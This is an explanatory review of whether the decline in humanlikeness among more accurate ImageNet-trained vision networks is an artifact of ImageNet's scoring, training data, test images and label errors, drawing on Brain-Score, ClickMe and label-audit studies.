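# Is the decline in humanlikeness among more accurate vision models an artifact of ImageNet?

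## What decline in humanlikeness is at issue, and what would make it an artifact of ImageNet?

Image classification is the task of naming the object in a photograph. Since 2012 the leading systems for it have been deep neural networks, programs with millions or billions of internal numbers that a training procedure adjusts using examples with known answers. Engineers usually rank these networks by their score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Psychologists and neuroscientists use them as models of how people and other primates recognise objects. For some years, networks with higher ImageNet scores also tended to resemble primate vision more closely.

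That link has weakened, and on some measures it has reversed. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, compared dozens of networks with monkey brain recordings and human behaviour, and found that the correlation between similarity and ImageNet accuracy faded among networks scoring 70% or more on ImageNet. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found a turning point at about the same accuracy, above which more accurate networks predicted the activity of monkey neurons less well. Newer results are mixed. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports that more accurate vision transformers, a now common network design, match human perceptual judgments less closely. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that better-performing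 models match human brain scans more closely.

There are two kinds of explanation for the decline. Very capable vision models may recognise objects in ways that primates do not, as Linsley and colleagues suspect, and they might do so whatever the data. Or the decline may come from ImageNet, which has peculiar categories and labels. These studies use ImageNet for up to three purposes: to score the models, to train them, and to supply the pictures on which researchers compare them with people.

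### ImageNet and its score

The full ImageNet collection holds about 14 million images filed under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. In studies of humanlikeness, "ImageNet" almost always means a smaller part of it, the classification set that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. This set has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class) and 50,000 validation images (50 per class). No class contains another, so there is no "dog" class, only 120 separate breeds, most of which the organisers added in 2012 to test finer distinctions. The breeds account for 6,000 validation images, or 12% of the score.

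Each image carries one label. A network produces a number for every class, and its first guess is the class with the highest number. Top-1 accuracy, called ImageNet accuracy from here on, is the share of validation images on which that guess matches the label:

accuracy = (number of images where first guess = label) / 50,000

One percentage point is thus 500 photographs. Each photograph has a single label because naming every object in more than a million pictures would have been very expensive. The organisers saw that a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and that a network answering "apple" would be marked wrong, so for the competition they allowed five guesses per image (top-5 accuracy). They also tried a graded score that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than mistaking a dog for a container ship, but dropped it because all the scores ranked the competitors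 in the same order. They had dropped it by 2012, when networks were far less accurate than they are now, so the matching rankings are weak evidence that the choice of score makes no difference among today's best models.

### Five measures of humanlikeness

Researchers use several measures of how humanlike a network is, and no single one captures it. Some of them compare networks with macaque monkeys as stand-ins for people.

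Error consistency is the agreement between a model and a person on which images they get wrong, corrected for chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it because accuracy reveals little about method: two observers can each miss 20 images in 100 and never miss the same one. The observed agreement is the share of images that both got right or both got wrong. The expected agreement is what two independent observers with the same accuracies would reach, which for accuracies p and q is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is then

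κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and a model 70. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If both are right on 62 images and both wrong on 12, the observed agreement is 0.74, so κ = 0.12 / 0.38, about 0.32. Independent observers would score 0 on average, and observers with identical patterns of error score 1. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, Geirhos and colleagues measured an average κ of 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. More recently, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that people still agree with each other on distorted images more than almost any model agrees with them.

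κ still depends partly on accuracy, even after the correction for chance. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that κ can be high only when the two accuracies are close. With the same person at 80%, a model at 80% can reach a κ of 1, but a model at 95% can reach only about 0.35, even if its five errors in 100 trials all fall among the person's twenty. A model that makes no errors scores 0. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes the same constraint in a widely used benchmark, where a classifier must roughly match human accuracy to reach the highest error consistency. A network that becomes more accurate than people can therefore look less human merely because it makes fewer errors.

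Feature importance maps show which regions of an image matter most to a classification. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, took most of their human maps from ClickMe, a game in which players uncover the informative parts of a photograph, piece by piece, for a network to recognise. Each map records how likely players were to click each pixel. For each network, they computed how strongly its decision responds to a small change in each pixel. They then took the rank correlation between the human and network maps and divided it by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players. The comparison is slightly uneven because the human map records what people believe matters, while the network's map comes from its actual computation.

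Neural predictivity is how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain responses to the same images. The original version of Brain-Score used recordings from two macaques, covering 88 neurons in visual area V4 and 168 in inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area that supports object recognition. For each neuron, Schrimpf and colleagues used part of the images to fit a linear formula that predicts the neuron's response from the activity of the network's units. They then correlated the formula's predictions for the remaining images with the recordings. The score for a brain area is the median over its neurons, averaged over repeated splits of the images. Because the formula has new weights for every neuron, a network can score well using information that matters little to its own classifications.

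In the odd-one-out task, people or models choose the least similar of three images. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, used 1.46 million human choices on THINGS, a set of images covering 1,854 kinds of object. For each trio, they found the two images with the most similar internal representations in a network and counted the third as the network's choice. Guessing would match the human choice a third of the time. The highest achievable agreement is about 67%, because people often disagree about trios such as a knife, a table and a candelabra.

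The perceptual similarity score measures a much lower-level likeness to humans. Its human judgments come from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), in which raters saw a small patch of a photograph and two altered versions, blurred or noisy for instance, and picked the version closer to the original. A network's pick is the version that produces internal activity closer to what the original produces, and the score is the average percentage of raters who made the same pick. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) give 73.9 as the upper limit, again because raters disagree, and 64.3 as the score of an untrained network. A drop of one point is therefore about a tenth of the range between them.

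A network can be humanlike on one of these measures but not on another. It might use the same parts of a picture as a person but make different mistakes, or order objects by similarity much as people do but judge blur poorly. A decline on one measure therefore doesn't establish a decline in humanlikeness in general.

### Three versions of the artifact claim

Accuracy and humanlikeness decouple when they stop being positively related. This decoupling is an artifact of ImageNet if replacing ImageNet would make it disappear. These studies use ImageNet in three ways, so the claim has three versions, and each needs its own experiment.

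According to the yardstick version, ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of capability, at least near the top of the range. A network might improve from 80% to 88% by learning fine distinctions between breeds, or by matching doubtful labels, without getting better at recognising objects in general. This can be tested by ranking the same networks by another measure of capability and keeping the human comparison unchanged. If the yardstick version is right, humanlikeness should keep rising across the whole range of the new measure. The absence of a decline would not be enough, because a measure unrelated to capability would also show no decline.

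According to the training version, humanlikeness declines because networks that learn from ImageNet's pictures and labels come to rely on shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the dataset but that people do not use to recognise the object. If so, networks of the same design trained on other data should keep becoming more humanlike as they improve, even when ranked by ImageNet accuracy. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained some networks on ImageNet and others on EcoSet, a set of over 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. A network trained without ImageNet's classes has no ImageNet accuracy, so Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on top of such networks to give them one.

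Adding other data to ImageNet is a much weaker test of whether ImageNet causes the decline than replacing it. Many of the networks in the 2025 analysis by Linsley and colleagues were first trained on far larger datasets, but all of those in its main set were trained on ImageNet last. If that last step is what changes a network's strategy, earlier training on more varied data would not reveal the effect.

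In the test-image version, the decline may appear only because networks and people are compared on ImageNet photographs. If so, new human data on other pictures, with the same networks and the same ranking, should show no decline. Some evidence supports this version. Across the same sixteen networks, Geirhos and colleagues found that error consistency rose with accuracy for silhouettes but fell with it for ordinary ImageNet photographs. This version could apply to the ClickMe maps, which are maps of ImageNet images, but it can't explain the decline that Kumar and colleagues report in the perceptual similarity score, which uses patches from other photograph collections. The original Brain-Score recordings also used other images, which showed computer-rendered objects on natural backgrounds, although Schrimpf and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet validation images to choose how to compress each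 network's activity before fitting it to neurons.

Testing on other images also introduces a confound, because networks often do worse on images unlike those they trained on. A change in humanlikeness may then reflect unfamiliar images rather than anything specific to ImageNet. To avoid this, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, chose brain recordings made with ImageNet-like photographs. This removes the confound but doesn't test whether the decline is an artifact of the test images.

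The three versions can also be true together, in which case changing one role at a time may miss the cause. ImageNet's organisers gathered the validation images in the same way as the training images, so a background that gives away the label in one set will tend to give it away in the other. A network that learns this shortcut in training therefore scores higher on the validation set. It may lose that advantage on a better test, but it still relies on the background and still differs from people. So a decline that persists when ImageNet is replaced in one role could still be an artifact of ImageNet. To rule that out, the decline would have to persist when ImageNet is replaced in all three roles at once.

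### Why a plateau is not a decline

Both a plateau and a decline count as decoupling, but a plateau is much easier to explain. It requires only that models gain accuracy in ways that don't affect the measure of humanlikeness. Learning to separate two breeds of terrier could raise a model's accuracy without changing its odd-one-out choices. Wrong labels could have a similar effect. If the best networks differ in accuracy mostly because some match more wrong labels by chance, their ranking is partly random, which weakens a positive correlation but does not by itself make it negative.

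A plateau can also come from the measure itself, either because scores are near their ceiling or because noise hides further gains. Noise is a problem for error consistency. Klein and colleagues recalculated published comparisons and found that many of the differences between networks were too small to be statistically significant.

Gokce and Schrimpf provide a clear case of levelling off, though against computing power and not against ImageNet accuracy. Across more than 600 networks, agreement with the brain recordings followed the curve

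S = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

where C is the computation spent on training, in rescaled units, and S is the score as a fraction of the best attainable. As C grows the last term shrinks towards zero, and S settles at 0.48, less than half of what is possible. The match to primate patterns of error kept improving with scale. Nothing in that result requires larger networks to lose anything they had. They stop gaining on one measure and go on gaining on another.

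A more accurate classifier may match humans less well because it has replaced features that people use with features that they do not. The arithmetic of the measure may also force the score down, as happens with κ once a network passes human accuracy, and such a fall does not imply a change of strategy. Bad labels could explain a decline if networks gained accuracy by reproducing the quirks of the labelling, and if the features they learned for that purpose displaced humanlike ones. Explaining a plateau does not require this extra step.

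Whether humanlikeness appears to decline can also depend on which networks the trend line follows. In 2025, Linsley and colleagues drew lines along the frontier, the networks that best match primates at each level of accuracy. Muttenthaler and colleagues used all their models and found almost no correlation (0.099) between odd-one-out accuracy and ImageNet accuracy. The frontier can fall while the average stays level, and it can fall by chance if there are few networks at the top of the accuracy range, because the best of a small group will usually score below the best of a large one.

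## How strong is the evidence that humanlikeness falls as ImageNet accuracy rises?

Most of the evidence for a decline comes from five studies. They leave little doubt that models stopped becoming more similar to primates as ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but it is less certain that the similarity then fell. The fall is clearest for feature importance maps and the perceptual similarity score. For monkey neurons, it depends a good deal on which networks the researchers included.

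All five studies rank networks by some version of ImageNet accuracy, and nearly all the networks learned from ImageNet.

| Study | Networks | Measure | Result as accuracy rises | ImageNet's roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrimpf and colleagues, 2018 | Dozens | Neural predictivity and behaviour | Plateau above 70% | Yardstick, training |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2022 | 722 | Perceptual similarity score | Decline above 20–40%, on very small images | Yardstick, training |
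| Fel and colleagues, 2022 | 84 | Feature importance maps; speeded decisions | Decline above about 75% (maps) and 63% (decisions) | All three |
| Linsley and colleagues, 2023 | 104 and 135 | Neural predictivity | Decline | Yardstick, training |
| Linsley and colleagues, 2025 | Hundreds | Neural predictivity; feature importance maps | Rise, then decline, from about 70% on Brain-Score | Yardstick, training; all three for the maps |

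### Monkey neurons

Schrimpf and colleagues scored networks by averaging their neural predictivity in V4, their neural predictivity in inferotemporal cortex, and a behavioural score for how well they reproduce which images people find hard. Below 70% ImageNet accuracy, this overall score rose almost linearly with accuracy (r = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight line and 0 is no linear relation). Above 70% the score plateaued, with no significant correlation overall and r = −0.04 across the eighteen networks whose scores they list in that range. But most of the networks below 70% were small ones that the team had built itself and saved at various stages of training, while those above it were mostly well-known published designs. Part of the steep early rise therefore comes from comparing half-trained networks with trained ones.

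Among the published networks, the inferotemporal cortex score contributed almost nothing to the rise. AlexNet, which started the current era of image recognition, scored 0.589 with an accuracy of 57.7%. PNASNet, the most accurate network in the study at 82.9%, scored 0.590. The behavioural score did improve, from 0.245 for AlexNet to 0.351 for PNASNet, though ResNet-101 reached 0.389 with an accuracy of only 77%.

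Even the plateau may partly reflect the limits of the data. The best network scored 0.606 in inferotemporal cortex against a ceiling of 0.817, but that ceiling depends only on how consistently each neuron responds to repeated showings of the same image. Schrimpf and colleagues caution that it may be unreasonable to expect one model to match every monkey's neurons. If so, the true limit is below 0.817, and the networks were closer to it than they appear.

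Five years later, with newer networks in the comparison, Linsley and colleagues reported a decline. They took the scores of 104 networks from the Brain-Score website. On three sets of recordings from inferotemporal cortex, the best match to the neurons fell as ImageNet accuracy rose. They then tested 135 networks on different recordings, from 95 neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, but in many positions, which let the researchers map how strongly each part of a picture drove the neurons. The decline appeared again, regardless of whether networks had learned from extra data, from unlabelled images, or from images altered to fool them.

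These neurons were not ideal because they came from areas that respond especially to faces, and ImageNet has no class for faces or people. Linsley and colleagues answer that the neurons also responded to other objects, and that the Brain-Score recordings, from object-selective neurons, gave the same result.

In 2025 Linsley and colleagues repeated the Brain-Score comparison with more recent entries. At the turning point near 70% accuracy, the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Because the trend line follows the frontier, its peak depends on very few networks. The designers of VOneGRCNN-52e-full, the network at the turning point, built it to predict neural responses better. Engineers built most of the more accurate networks to classify images. Some of the fall after 70% may therefore reflect a difference in the designers' aims.

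Their other neural comparison avoids this problem. It uses about 370 networks, judging by the paper's percentages, from a public library of standard computer vision models. The turning point is TResNet, an ordinary image classifier. Among these networks, 111 classified ImageNet images about as well as people and four did better. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. Similarly, in the 2023 study, a network with 74.3% accuracy and another with 84.9% predicted the neurons equally well. Such pairs are as consistent with a plateau in how well networks match neurons as with a decline.

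Linsley and colleagues also divided the library's networks at the turning point and asked which features of a network explained how well it matched the neurons. In the less accurate group, accuracy and the amount of training data both mattered. In the more accurate group, no design choice mattered, whether size, depth, type of architecture or variety of training data. They conclude that the methods behind superhuman accuracy are unrelated to those that govern primate vision. But the more accurate networks may differ too little from one another for any pattern to show. The paper's abstract cautiously describes alignment as "plateauing—and in some cases worsening".

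The neural evidence also comes from fewer recordings than the number of studies suggests. The 2018 study shares its recordings, from two macaques, with one of the three Brain-Score comparisons in the 2023 paper and with the Brain-Score comparison in the 2025 paper. The 2023 and 2025 papers also use the same face-area recordings.

### Perceptual similarity

Kumar and colleagues trained their own networks so they could change one thing at a time. They shrank the ImageNet pictures to 64 × 64 pixels, the size of the patches the human raters had judged, so accuracies in their study are lower than usual. With standard training settings, ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 52.0% and a perceptual similarity score of 68.5. EfficientNet-B5 was more accurate, at 66.3%, but scored lower, at 67.2. The six-layer ResNet-6 had the highest score of the networks trained with standard settings, 69.1. Among networks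 more accurate than ResNet-6, the correlation between accuracy and score was −0.84.

The fall from ResNet-6 to EfficientNet-B5 is 1.9 points, about a fifth of the distance between an untrained network and the human limit. This fall is small but better established than the neural decline, because it also appears within single network designs. ResNet-50 scored 69.7 after its first few passes through the training images and 68.2 at the end of training. Each time the training schedule changed the learning rate, its accuracy jumped and its perceptual similarity score dropped. Kumar and colleagues usually found the same inverted U when they varied a network's width, its depth, or the penalty on large weights.

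When they varied the length of training, the score peaked at 15–25% accuracy for ResNets and at 40–50% for vision transformers. Wrong labels in the validation set can hardly determine how networks rank at such low accuracies, so they are a poor explanation for this decline. This decline may also have little in common with the one that Linsley and colleagues place near 70% accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues looked for a cause but didn't find one. The inverted U remained when they compared summaries of whole images instead of matching them point by point. Networks with low scores were not generally less sensitive to the distortions, and they didn't rely more on fine detail. When the researchers trained an extra layer on human judgments, the gap between ResNet-6 and the far deeper ResNet-200 shrank from 1.5 points to 0.8, but the small network stayed ahead. The large network evidently still contained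 some of the information that people use, in a form that the standard comparison missed.

### Feature importance maps

Humanlikeness falls most in feature importance maps. Of the 84 networks that Fel and colleagues compared with the ClickMe maps, DenseNet-121 did best. Its maps agreed with human maps 38% as well as human maps agree with each other. Schrimpf and colleagues list its ImageNet accuracy as 74.5%. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network in the comparison at 85.8%, reached only 22%. BagNet-33, which recognises objects from small image patches and has an accuracy of 63%, also reached 22%.

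All of these figures are low. Fel and colleagues also averaged the human maps into a single map, which mostly marks the middle of the picture, and compared it with the human map for each image. Only half of the networks matched the human maps better than this average did.

Fel and colleagues found the same trend in two further tests. One used maps for 200 images from Clicktionary, a game in which one player reveals parts of an object and another person, rather than a network, guesses what it is. In the other, 199 people saw pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible and had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. The team then compared how quickly people and networks became accurate as more of the object appeared. BagNet-33 came closest to people, so humanlikeness peaked at 63% ImageNet accuracy, more than ten points lower than for the ClickMe maps.

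In the 2025 version of the ClickMe comparison, the most humanlike network was yet another one, a ResNet-50 variant with adversarial training, meaning it was trained to give the same answer despite small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. Feature importance maps depend on how a network responds to such changes, so adversarial training directly affects what the test measures, which may be why this network did best. If so, humanlikeness drops among the more accurate networks partly because they lack this training.

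Fel and colleagues' 2022 study and both papers by Linsley and colleagues come largely from one group at Brown University and share data and methods. Kumar and colleagues at Google provide the main evidence of a decline from outside that group, but they measured a much lower-level kind of resemblance.

### Responses and contrary results

No direct reply to the 2025 paper seems to have been published, but two later works are relevant. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports a positive correlation (r = 0.53) between ImageNet accuracy and similarity to brain recordings across 594 vision models. Similarity rises logarithmically with accuracy, so the gains shrink as models become more accurate.

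This result is weaker evidence against a decline than it seems. A correlation over the whole range of accuracy can be positive even if humanlikeness falls among the best networks, because the earlier rise can outweigh that fall. Fitting a logarithmic curve cannot reveal the fall either, because a logarithmic curve that rises never turns downward. The result does count against any claim that accurate networks in general match brains worse than inaccurate ones.

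*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites the 2025 paper and treats divergence from the brain as a possibility. Its main concern is that a high alignment score may not be enough to show that a network works like a brain. If so, a falling score is also hard to interpret, since a network could lose predictive power without working less like a brain.

### Many networks, few independent cases

The usual significance tests treat every network as a separate piece of evidence, but networks come in families. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, for example, have the same basic design and differ mainly in their number of layers. If one of them matches people well, the others probably will too.

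*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* tests this by giving each network a list of numbers that describe its agreement with people under many kinds of image distortion, then comparing the distances between these lists. Networks from one narrow family, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, tended to be closer to each other than to other networks of the same broad type. The effect varied between families and was generally stronger for images less like those used in training.

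Survey statisticians have a formula for what such clustering costs. If n items fall into groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group, then an average over all of them is only as precise as one over

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items. Suppose that 135 networks came in fifteen families of nine, with ρ = 0.8. They would be worth 135 / 7.4, or about 18 independent networks. A correlation loses precision in a similar way when accuracy also clusters by family. This weakens evidence on both sides. *Alignment between Brains and AI* gives a p-value below 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for its positive correlation, which would be far less extreme if the analysis counted families instead of networks.

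Families can also create a trend that none of them shows by itself. The scores that Schrimpf and colleagues published provide an example. Above 70% accuracy the correlation with Brain-Score is close to zero, but if the cut-off moves to 75%, leaving eleven networks, it becomes −0.74. That looks like a steep decline. Nearly all of it, however, is a gap between two groups of designs:

- Five of the eleven are ResNets and DenseNets. They have accuracies between 75.6% and 77.8%, and their average Brain-Score is 0.543.
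- The other six are Inception, Xception and NASNet designs. They have accuracies between 78.0% and 82.9%, and their average is 0.527.

Among the six more accurate networks, the correlation is slightly positive (0.12). Among the three ResNets, the scores are nearly identical (0.540, 0.542 and 0.541). So the data cannot show whether higher accuracy lowered the score or whether Inception-like designs match primates a little less well and also happen to be more accurate.

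Over the wider range, some model families show opposite trends. From the first version of Inception to the fourth, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 80.2% and Brain-Score fell from 0.532 to 0.524. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 77.8% and Brain-Score rose from 0.531 to 0.541, with a dip in between.

Accuracy also tends to rise alongside other changes that could affect humanlikeness directly. Newer networks often have new architectures, larger input images, more training data and heavier augmentation (cropping, flipping or otherwise altering training images to add variety). Kumar and colleagues isolated one of these factors by training five designs on the centre of each picture instead of on random crops. In ResNet-50, ResNet-200 and one of the vision transformers, accuracy fell and the perceptual similarity score rose by 0.7, 1.2 and 0.9 points respectively. Someone comparing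 only the finished networks might attribute the higher scores to lower accuracy, when the change in cropping had caused both.

Other changes do not follow this pattern. When Kumar and colleagues increased dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, accuracy and perceptual similarity fell together. How a network gains or loses accuracy therefore seems to matter more than its final accuracy.

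Apart from the work of Kumar and colleagues, most of this evidence comes from comparing networks that other people had already trained, which cannot separate these influences. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also uses ready-made networks. It makes no causal claims, partly for this reason and partly because it has only one trained copy of each network, so a difference between designs could be an accident of one training run. Kumar and colleagues trained each of their standard networks five times, and the differences between runs were small. Together with their experiments on single designs, this makes theirs the best evidence that a decline can occur within a family. For neurons and feature importance maps, the comparable experiment would be to follow single designs through training, or to vary their size while keeping the training recipe fixed.

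### Whether the trade-off is necessary

Ordinary training on ImageNet rewards a network for producing the right label, whichever part of the picture it uses. Fel and colleagues added a reward for using the parts that people use. They call the method the neural harmonizer, and for each training image with a ClickMe map it works as follows:

1. It computes the network's own feature importance map.
2. It shrinks the human map and the network's map to several sizes, so that they can be compared both in outline and in detail.
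3. It rescales both maps to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and sets everything below average to zero. Only the regions that matter most then count.
4. It measures the difference between the two maps at each size and adds the differences to the quantity that training tries to minimise.

That quantity, the loss, becomes

loss = classification error + λ₁ × (sum of map differences over all sizes) + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights)

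where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. The last term is the usual penalty on large weights. ClickMe covers fewer than 200,000 of ImageNet's images. For the rest, the network learns from the label alone.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. A vision transformer's agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by four points. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNet-B0's agreement rose considerably, but its accuracy rose very little. To check whether the training recipe alone explained the higher accuracy, they trained ResNet-50 and VGG16 with the same recipe but without the human maps, and these networks only matched their published accuracies. They do not report this check for the vision transformer.

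Networks trained on ClickMe maps naturally match other ClickMe maps better, so their improvement on tests that played no part in the training is more informative. Harmonized networks also made more humanlike decisions about partly hidden animals. In 2023 Linsley and colleagues harmonized six networks, which predicted the monkey neurons' responses significantly better than the best of their 135 other networks but still explained only 50–60% of the variation.

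A network can therefore become more accurate and more humanlike at once, without any change to its architecture. The frontier in these studies marks the limit of what engineers had built with ordinary training, and a different kind of training moved several networks past it. It is still unknown whether this works at the top of the accuracy range. Fel and colleagues did not harmonize the largest models of the time, such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, because training them costs too much.

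The harmonizer provides evidence both for and against an artifact. Harmonized networks learn from the same ImageNet pictures and labels as other networks, so nothing in ImageNet forces a network to adopt a nonhuman strategy. Their gains in accuracy also count against the idea that the ImageNet score penalises humanlike features, at least for networks of middling accuracy. But training on the labels alone evidently allows a network to use cues that people ignore. This could be peculiar to ImageNet, if its pictures are unusually rich in such cues, or true of any collection of labelled photographs. Harmonizing cannot show which, because it does not replace ImageNet in any of its roles. Fel and colleagues considered it just as likely that recent gains in accuracy come at least partly from shortcuts in ImageNet, and they doubted how much a superhuman score means when the labels are noisy.

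## Do wrong and ambiguous labels distort the highest ImageNet scores?

Fel and colleagues had good reason to doubt superhuman scores. In the latest audit, annotators rejected about one ImageNet label in eight, and the best classifiers seem to reproduce more than half of the wrong labels, so near the top of the scale, ImageNet accuracy partly measures how well a network predicts the labels, right or wrong. But correcting the labels barely changes the order of networks trained on ImageNet, and humanlikeness starts to fall at accuracies where most of a network's errors are real. Wrong labels in the validation set therefore explain little of the decline. It is harder to rule out wrong labels in the training set as a cause, because they can affect what the network learns.

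### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet's organisers started with the name of a class and searched for photographs of it, rather than asking people to name the object in each photograph. They entered the class's WordNet synonyms into several image search engines, and also searched with the parent category added ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and in other languages. Every picture they found was given the class they had searched for as its proposed label. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw a grid of these pictures with a description of the class, and selected those that contained such an object. A picture entered ImageNet if a convincing majority selected it.

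The workers did not know the other 999 classes, so they could not tell when another one fitted better, and they were told to ignore any other objects. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, measured the consequences on 10,000 validation images, ten per class. They collected other plausible labels from the guesses of ten networks and asked new annotators the original question about each label separately. On nearly 40% of the images, annotators accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's. The search query probably determined the labels of many of these images more than human judgment did.

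Next, they showed annotators all the plausible labels for each picture at once and asked them to pick out every object and the main one. More than a fifth of the pictures, 2,156, contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of those, most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the ImageNet label. A network that always named the annotators' main object would be marked wrong on all 650. Real networks gave the ImageNet label much more often than they would have by naming one of the objects at random.

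A network can do this with photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet. Many of them also show a military uniform, which is more prominent, but pictures from the uniform class rarely show a pickelhaube. A network that learns this can answer "pickelhaube" whenever it detects both. The answer is true, since the helmet is there, but the network reached it by predicting which label the organisers proposed.

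Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, compared networks with an imaginary "unbiased oracle" that knows all the correct labels for a picture and names one at random. Photographs of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so the oracle would match ImageNet's label on only 29.9% of the pictures in that class. Noisy Student, one of the best networks of the time, matched the label on 71.1%. The top networks outperformed the oracle across 253 ambiguous classes, and Beyer and colleagues attribute a significant fraction of progress on ImageNet to networks exploiting patterns in which correct label ImageNet uses.

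The networks' lead over the oracle probably overstates the problem, because people don't name objects at random either. They tend to name the main object, which is also ImageNet's label in about two-thirds of the multi-object pictures that Tsipras and colleagues examined. Some of the lead may therefore come from humanlike choices. The 650 pictures where people and ImageNet disagree are better evidence that networks exploit the labelling.

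### How many labels are wrong

Estimates range from 6% to 20%, mostly because the auditors counted different things.

The lowest figure comes from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used a ResNet-50 to flag 5,440 validation images whose labels looked doubtful, and showed each to five workers. For 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three workers confirmed the label. Experts then checked a sample that included unflagged images and found problems with 16% of the unflagged ones, which raised the estimate to about 20%. But in more than half of those unflagged problem cases, the recorded label was correct but incomplete, because another label was also correct.

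Beyer and colleagues used six networks to suggest labels, and kept the original label for images where all six agreed with it. For each of the other 24,889 images, five workers judged up to eight candidate labels side by side. ReaL accuracy (for "reassessed labels") counts a model's first guess as correct if it matches any accepted label. ImageNet's own labels score 90.0% on this measure.

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) compared the earlier audits. More than one team had checked 57% of the validation images, but those teams all agreed on only 33% of the validation set. One reason is that some classes have no clear boundary. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, as are "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and "tiger cat" includes striped house cats, South American wildcats and actual tigers. Wild animals are a particular problem.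 According to *Bugs in the Data* (2022), 11.5% of wild-animal classes lack a clear definition.

The same Czech group therefore rewrote the class definitions before relabelling the whole validation set. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to draw a box around every object that stands out at first sight. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. In total, 3.8% of the images contained no object from any ImageNet class, and another 8.3% contained one, but not the one on the label. A third of the images contained objects from several classes.

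These annotators were not experts on animal species and could see suggestions from other models, so their labels may also be wrong. In an earlier trial, the team showed annotators images for which GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model for text and images, gave a different answer from theirs. About half the time, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined a network's mistakes instead. ViT-3B, a large vision transformer, scored 89.5% on ImageNet. On 20,000 images for which an earlier team had recorded all the acceptable labels it could find, the network still made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five researchers reviewed them all and judged that 298 (44%) were correct, unclear or the fault of a bad label. About 40% of the remaining 378 were major errors, which a person who understood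 the classes would find obviously wrong. The network's error rate was therefore about one image in ten by its ImageNet score, but about one in fifty by the panel's judgment.

A similar network benefited much less from Volkov and colleagues' relabeling. EVA-02, the most accurate network in their comparison, scored 91.3% with the old labels and 91.4% with the new ones, so it was still wrong on about one image in twelve. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed only images on which a network disagreed with the accepted labels, so they could not catch it agreeing with a wrong label, as Volkov and colleagues' annotators could. The new labels removed some of EVA-02's apparent mistakes but exposed about as many others.

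### How a worse network can rank higher

Suppose that a share w of the labels is wrong, that a network is right on a share a of the correctly labelled images, and that it matches a share m of the wrong labels. Then

ImageNet accuracy = (1 − w) × a + w × m

Suppose 6% of the labels are wrong. Model A is right on 90% of the correctly labelled images and never matches a wrong label, so it scores 0.94 × 0.90 = 84.6%. Model B is right on only 88% of the correctly labelled images but matches 40% of the wrong labels, so it scores 0.94 × 0.88 + 0.06 × 0.40 = 85.1%. Model B ranks higher even though it recognises fewer objects, because it loses 1.9 points to Model A on the correctly labelled images but gains 2.4 on the mislabelled ones.

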